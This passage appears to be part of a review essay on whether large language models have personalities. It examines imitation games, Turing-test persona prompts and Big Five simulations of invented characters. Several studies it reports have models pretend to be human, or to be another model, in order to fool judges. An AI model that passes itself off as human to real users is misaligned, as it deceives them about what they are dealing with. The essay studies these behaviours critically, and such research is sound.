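*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) turned this into the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats with two players about an imaginary problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. One player is someone the interrogator knows, and the other imitates that person. The game is hard even when everyone is human. In 30 rounds among groups who knew one another, interrogators identified the real person 17 times.

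The researchers then had Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate the study's lead author. Its prompt contained a 2,400-word autobiography, notes on his writing style, and his scores on a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, which the researchers converted into adjectives using the method of Serapio-García and colleagues. A search program added relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages covering ten years. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one player was an AI.

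In ten rounds, Gemini took the author's place against a friend who tried to imitate him, and the interrogator chose Gemini as the real author seven times. In another 20 rounds, Gemini played against the author, and interrogators chose Gemini seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that Gemini was more convincing than the author's friends and less convincing than the author.

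The friends' comments are more revealing than the scores. Gemini picked up the author's vocabulary and emojis but overused them. It conveyed some of his broad traits but missed finer ones. One friend said the author would have been "more proactive", and another said he would have pushed back when called incompetent. Others complained of repetition, vague answers and a message that wrapped up everything at once.

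Chatbots often give agreeable, evasive summaries, so this may be a default manner showing through an assigned character. That would count against Shanahan and colleagues' view that the model has no voice of its own. But the evidence is weak. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their prompt told Gemini to stay on topic, which could have discouraged it from arguing, and they tested only one model playing one man. If the same faults appeared when Gemini imitated twenty very different people, the prompt would be a much less likely cause.

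Familiarity also makes judges harder to fool. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related test in which imitations of a volunteer failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Unlike acquaintances, strangers can't check an imitation against the real person, so they can judge only whether it is plausible.

### Passing for another model

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, removed people from the game altogether. Call the two models A and B. B acts as the judge and talks to an unknown partner, which half the time is another copy of B and half the time is A under instructions to imitate B. A passes if

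probability that B judges correctly ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is the margin above guessing that the experimenter allows. With ε = 0.1, for example, A passes as long as B is right no more than 60 per cent of the time.

Nine models played 2,160 games with one another. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, fooling the other models in 91 per cent of its games on average, while the small Ministral 8B managed 38 per cent. But GPT-5.4 was a weaker judge than Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging correctly only 55 per cent of the time compared with Gemini's 81 per cent.

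If models had no distinctive habits or abilities, a judge could not tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.6, judging Gemini's imitation of it, was right in 40 per cent of games when it could send one message and in 90 per cent when it could send three or more. When the researchers let Gemini question a copy of Claude before the game, a single question was enough for Gemini's imitation to succeed. What Gemini learned from one copy of Claude helped it fool another, which suggests that Claude behaves fairly consistently.

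That regularity may reflect ability rather than personality, since a judge could recognize its own copy by which problems the copy can solve. Judges asked about science, logic and coding as well as style, and most results held up when the researchers banned questions about identity and style.

### What a pass shows about personality

Jones and Bergen used the same GPT-4.5 model with both prompts, so any intrinsic personality it had stayed the same, and the rise from 36 to 73 per cent must have come from the assigned character. The higher figure shows that GPT-4.5 could simulate an introverted young person well enough to convince strangers for a few minutes. It gives almost no information about whether GPT-4.5 is introverted when nobody assigns it a character.

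The condition without a character didn't test the default model either, because GPT-4.5's prompt still included an instruction to pretend to be human. An ordinary assistant would identify itself as an AI and lose at once. A model might also lose because its manner was very stable, if judges recognized that manner as a chatbot's.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine a pass, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This is a good answer to the question of whether machines can pass, but the difference between prompting and training matters more for personality. If a developer trained a model to be an introverted 19-year-old, and it stayed that way across many conversations with no persona prompt, the introversion would count as intrinsic. An interrogator reading eight messages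 couldn't tell the trained model from the prompted one, but someone could do so by removing the prompt and watching for longer.

Bai and colleagues invoke the Turing test against critics who ask about real personality. But researchers who run the test have to distinguish the model from the character it plays to make sense of their results. Saying that "GPT-4.5 passed" is misleading unless one adds which character it was playing.

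One could reply, with good evidence, that the ability to sustain a character is itself a stable property of the model. GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMA with the same persona prompt, among both undergraduates and online participants, so the character can't explain the difference. In the nine-model experiment, models that scored higher on a general index of capabilities also tended to succeed more often as imitators, with a rank correlation of about .73. Rewording the instructions did not systematically change the results among the three leading models.

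So the experiments measure an ability of the model rather than a personality trait. The correlation with general capability supports this, because a capable model can play Camila or Valentina equally well.

A better candidate for a trait is how readily a model takes on a character and how long it stays in character without reminders. León-Domínguez and colleagues repeated GPT-4o's instructions before every reply because, in early trials, it had strayed from them as the conversation went on. Models may differ consistently in this respect. Such a difference would be a disposition, closer to the strictness in following instructions that Zierahn and colleagues propose as a trait for language models than to anything in the Big Five. A win rate can't measure it, because a model that drops its character halfway through may still fool the judge, and one that keeps to a dull or formal character may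 lose. Researchers would have to assign each model many characters, give it no further reminders, and record when it drops each character and what replaces it.

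## Evidence from simulated characters

Bai and colleagues argue that human questionnaires are the right test for a model that only plays human characters. Their experiments used one model, version 3.0 of DeepSeek's chatbot, and the 120-item Big Five questionnaire.

### Telling five characters apart

Bai and colleagues first checked whether the model could keep its characters distinct. They picked five characters at random from a set the model had written, then cut each description down to a line or so. One shortened description was just "You are a 23-year-old woman." The model took the questionnaire 300 times for each version of each character. A clustering program then grouped the results by Big Five scores, without information about which character had produced them.

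To score the sorting, they used the adjusted Rand index. It takes every pair of results, checks whether the program was right to put them together or apart, and corrects for luck:

adjusted Rand index = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Random sorting scores about 0 and perfect sorting scores 1. Suppose two characters have equally many results, and the program places a share *p* of each character's results correctly. It is right about a pair of results if it places both correctly or both wrongly, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Chance agreement is ½, so the index is (2*p* − 1)².

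For all five characters together, the index rose from 0.73 with thin descriptions to 0.98 with full ones. Most of the improvement came from distinguishing the 23-year-old woman from another woman aged 21. For these two alone, the index rose from 0.08 to 0.92, which corresponds to an increase from about 64 to 98 per cent of results sorted correctly. The other four pairs tested already scored at least 0.95 with thin descriptions. Bai and colleagues conclude that extra detail helps most when two characters have similar personalities.

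The experiment shows that the model answers fairly consistently when given the same description and differently when given another. But the characters are invented, so there are no real scores to check the answers against. The full descriptions covered personality as well as lifestyle, clothing and hairstyle, so the model may partly have been repeating them.

The thin descriptions have a different problem, which is that the model's answers vary too little within each one. Its scores for a 24-year-old Black man in the United States and a 55-year-old man of Asian-Pacific Islander descent were so distinct that the program sorted about 99 per cent of them correctly. Many people fit each description, and nobody could tell the two groups apart that reliably from their Big Five scores. If the model were simulating people who fit a description, its answers should vary about as much as theirs do.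 The low index for the two young women is therefore more realistic than the high ones for the other pairs.

Bai and colleagues also report that fuller descriptions made a character's scores converge, but their main measure may not show this. That measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far a result lies from the centre relative to the usual spread. If they used each character's own spread, as is standard, doubling that spread would leave every distance unchanged.

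They call these experiments "empirical proof of the existence of LLM-simulated personalities". That is fair if a simulated personality is only a repeatable pattern of questionnaire answers. Their claim that a model playing a role "can be said to possess personality traits" goes further, because the characters only filled in the questionnaire.

### Four populations and their age curves

Average Big Five scores change with age in similar ways in different countries, so Bai and colleagues checked whether simulated populations would show the same pattern. They built four populations of 600 characters. For the standard population, a program drew facts such as age, occupation and income from an old US census dataset, and the model filled in the rest of each life. The second population reused those descriptions with an instruction not to appear perfect or idealized. For the third, novel-style population,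 the model wrote each character as a novelist would, in at least 2,000 words. The last was made up of literary characters from Wikidata, a public database.

The table gives the distance between the simulated and human curves, so smaller numbers mean a closer match. The overall distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances for the five traits.

| Population | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Overall |
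|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.23 | 21.05 | 28.74 | 34.48 | 37.92 | 70.25 |
| Standard, told not to appear perfect | 26.50 | 24.39 | 30.80 | 29.16 | 30.50 | 63.45 |
| Novel-style | 9.98 | 30.80 | 11.92 | 27.55 | 25.95 | 51.21 |
| Literary characters | 4.85 | 13.77 | 11.07 | 13.23 | 7.28 | 23.75 |

The standard characters were too agreeable, too conscientious and much too calm. The overall distance from the human curves then fell at every step, by about two-thirds in total. Extraversion was an exception. Bai and colleagues say the novel-style method "significantly corrected" it. That may be true of the slope of the extraversion curve, but the curve's distance from the human one had grown by almost half.

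The paper doesn't report how far apart the curves of two samples of real people would be, so it is hard to know how good a distance of 23.75 is. The curves are also averages, so two simulated 40-year-olds could swap all their answers without changing the curves.

### Whether the results amount to a scaling law

Bai and colleagues infer a "scaling law" from the falling distances, meaning that more detailed and realistic descriptions produce more humanlike personality scores. In machine learning, a scaling law usually relates performance to a measurable quantity, such as a model's parameter count, over a wide range. Bai and colleagues have four conditions and no measure of detail, and they acknowledge that a description's length is a poor substitute for one. They also tested only one model, so they can't tell whether the pattern would hold for others.

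Several things besides detail changed between the populations. Telling the model not to appear perfect reduced the distance by 6.80 without adding anything to the descriptions. The largest reduction, from 51.21 to 23.75, came from replacing the model's characters with ones created by human authors. Wikidata stores structured facts, so its entries aren't necessarily more detailed than a 2,000-word story. The model had probably also read about many of these characters during training. Fiction includes many villains and worriers, who would lower the average agreeableness and raise the average neuroticism of an unrealistically pleasant population.

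In an appendix, Bai and colleagues give a reason to think the source of a profile matters. When a model writes a character and then answers as that character, its own preferences can affect both steps, a problem they call "double bias". They conclude that invented characters face "inherent and critical challenges". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, *More Detailed and Realistic Persona Profile Is All You Need*, unless "realistic" means that the model didn't write the profile.

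More detail can also make a simulation worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) added attributes to characters one at a time and measured how far apart the characters' activations were in several models. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 for characters with only an age and gender to 5.90 for the most detailed ones. They also had characters predict whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement. Characters with only an age and gender were right 61.80 per cent of the time, compared with 52.66 per cent for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.74 per cent for profiles defined by experts.

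These results are good evidence against a general rule that richer descriptions produce better simulations, but they don't directly refute Bai and colleagues. Predicting how a crowd will react is a different task from answering a questionnaire in character, and characters with similar activations could still give different answers.

### Typical answers and particular people

A simulated population can have the right averages even if its members don't resemble particular real people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 characters, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each character, then compared the answers with those of the matching participant. The correlations were only 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

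Those figures are better than they look, because the attributes explained only 19.2 per cent of the variance in the real people's answers. Even the best possible prediction from the attributes would therefore correlate at about 0.44 (√0.192) with individuals' answers. The models' answers correlated much more strongly with the typical answer for each description, at 0.59 and 0.55. But the descriptions had far too strong an effect on the models' answers. On a common scale, they accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation among the simulated answers as among the human ones.

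Suppose 70 per cent of the people who fit a description distrust politicians. A model that answers "distrust" for all of them will be right 70 per cent of the time. If it instead answers "distrust" at random 70 per cent of the time, it will give a realistic mix of answers but match individuals only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A simulation therefore can't always be as accurate as possible about individuals and also vary as people do. Asking the same character repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variety either. Suchecki and Florès found that variation between runs was only 12 per cent as large as the human variation that the descriptions left unexplained.

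Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, ran a similar test with personality. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people who had taken a Big Five test, and had the models fill in a 60-item questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but two smaller models had an error of 0.47 without seeing any posts. The sample was unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that describes everyone as open will do well on average. For the least open quarter of the sample, GPT-4's error was about 1.1 points.

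Longer texts didn't reliably reduce the error, which is more evidence against a simple rule that more detail improves accuracy. GPT-4 did better when Di Cursi and colleagues gave it the person's actual trait scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, but the three smaller models still did poorly for people with very high or very low scores. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better. Their answers would still need to be compared with answers produced without any posts, because a low average error doesn't show whether a model used the information about the person.

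### The relationships between answers

Many researchers want to use simulated respondents to study how variables are related, such as whether engaged employees perform better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models against 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about organizational change, engagement and performance at work. The models usually got the direction of the relationships right. On a combined measure of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81. A statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82.

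The simulated data performed worse in practice than that near-tie suggests. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a prediction formula to simulated employees and applied it to real ones, its average *R*² was −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average for everyone. A formula fitted to human data had an *R*² of 0.28. The simulated data also contained statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data contained none, so a researcher relying on the simulation could have reported four effects in employees that were not found in the real ones.

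The difficulty may come partly from describing people in words. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) instead used five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, to control the answers of two open models. To do this, they trained small additions to the models on 15,775 people's answers to 30 questionnaire items. They then simulated a population with a human mix of traits and gave it 20 items left out of the training.

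To compare the factor structure with the human one, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient, where λ is the loading of an item on a factor:

congruence = Σ(λ in people × λ in simulation) ÷ √(Σ(λ in people)² × Σ(λ in simulation)²)

If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 in people and 0.4 and 0.3 in a simulation, the pattern is the same, so the congruence is 1. If the simulated loadings are 0 and 0.5, the congruence is 0.6. Two halves of the human sample had an average congruence of 0.99. The trained models had congruences of 0.85 and 0.87 with the human data. Ordinary persona prompts produced values of 0.46 to 0.50, and a model with no information about traits had a congruence of 0.28.

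Milano and Marocco tested the persona prompts only on a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might do much better. The test was also partly circular, as they acknowledge, because the human trait scores they fed into the models came from all 50 items, including the 20 they used for the test. They therefore checked relationships that they hadn't built in. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit in all ten trained versions, as it is in people, and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership. But openness correlated with grit at 0.37 in the simulation and only 0.08 in people, and good qualities still tended to occur together in the same simulated characters.

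### Good scores from caricatures

A character can reproduce the intended scores and still be a stereotype. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models invent a person to fit each of 826 questionnaires that GPT-4o had completed for an earlier simulation. A small Llama model made all its characters white heterosexual men.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary characters rose from 29 to 89 per cent in GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 per cent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no studies that link the trait with being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models are treating these identities as signs of a disorder.

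Yet the questionnaire scores looked good. When GPT-4o's original characters retook the test, their average neuroticism was 3.06 out of 6, compared with 3.08 in the questionnaires they were based on. This may be partly because the models had copied test items into the descriptions. For example, an item about keeping "in the background on social occasions" became a character who "rarely stays in the background during social occasions". Such a character will answer that item correctly even if the rest of the description is unrealistic.

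Moral dilemmas test characters on something other than the traits in their prompts. In *When AI “possesses” personality*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ERNIE 4.0 and GPT-4 could play different levels of good and evil personality, and that the assigned personality changed their moral judgments. In 2026, Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues compared 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek with those of 404 people and got a less favourable result, according to *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a Beautiful Minds article by a co-author of one of the scales they used. Like people with dark traits, characters given those traits paid less attention to moral rules, but they ignored the rules almost completely. Machiavellian, narcissistic, psychopathic and sadistic characters also responded in much the same way, even though the researchers had explained the differences to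 the models, and the benevolent characters were just as hard to tell apart.

These results are compatible because a model can play different levels of goodness using a single scale from good to bad, but needs more than that to play a narcissist differently from a sadist. Someone who measured only narcissism, and only in characters assigned to be narcissists, would find high scores and could easily miss the model's failure to distinguish the two.

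### Which checks a simulation needs

How much a matching questionnaire score proves depends on what the simulation is for. Someone who only wants to know the average extraversion of 30-year-olds can compare the simulated and human averages, preferably checking the gap against the difference between two human samples. Individual accuracy would add little for that purpose. The age curves make roughly this comparison.

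If a simulated character is meant to represent a particular person, researchers need that person's own answers for comparison. They also need to examine people with unusual scores separately and test how well the model does with no information about the person. In studies of how traits relate to one another or to anything else, the factor structure and the correlations with outside measures matter more than the averages, because the averages can be accurate even when those relationships are wrong.

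Testing whether simulated people predict how real people behave requires comparing the behaviour of both. Researchers could give both groups the same task, such as dividing money with a stranger, and check whether the same traits go with the same choices. Bai and colleagues' questionnaire can't replace this comparison, particularly since Kocielnik and colleagues found that assigning models a character made their self-reports steadier but didn't restore the link between those reports and the models' behaviour.

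### Why a perfect simulation would leave intrinsic personality open

A model that passed all these checks would play anxious and calm people equally well, so its success, as with the characters in the Turing tests, would reveal almost nothing about its own default character. Bai and colleagues similarly write that richer details leave the model "less freedom" to add its own preferences.

A simulation's mistakes are more informative. GPT-4's openness scores were off by about 1.1 points for the least open people but only 0.2 for the most open, so it probably made many of the least open people seem more open than they were. If its answers without a persona lean the same way, its default character may be influencing the simulation, as Gemini's may have done when it imitated one man for his friends. The same mistake could also come from an inaccurate representation of what people are like.
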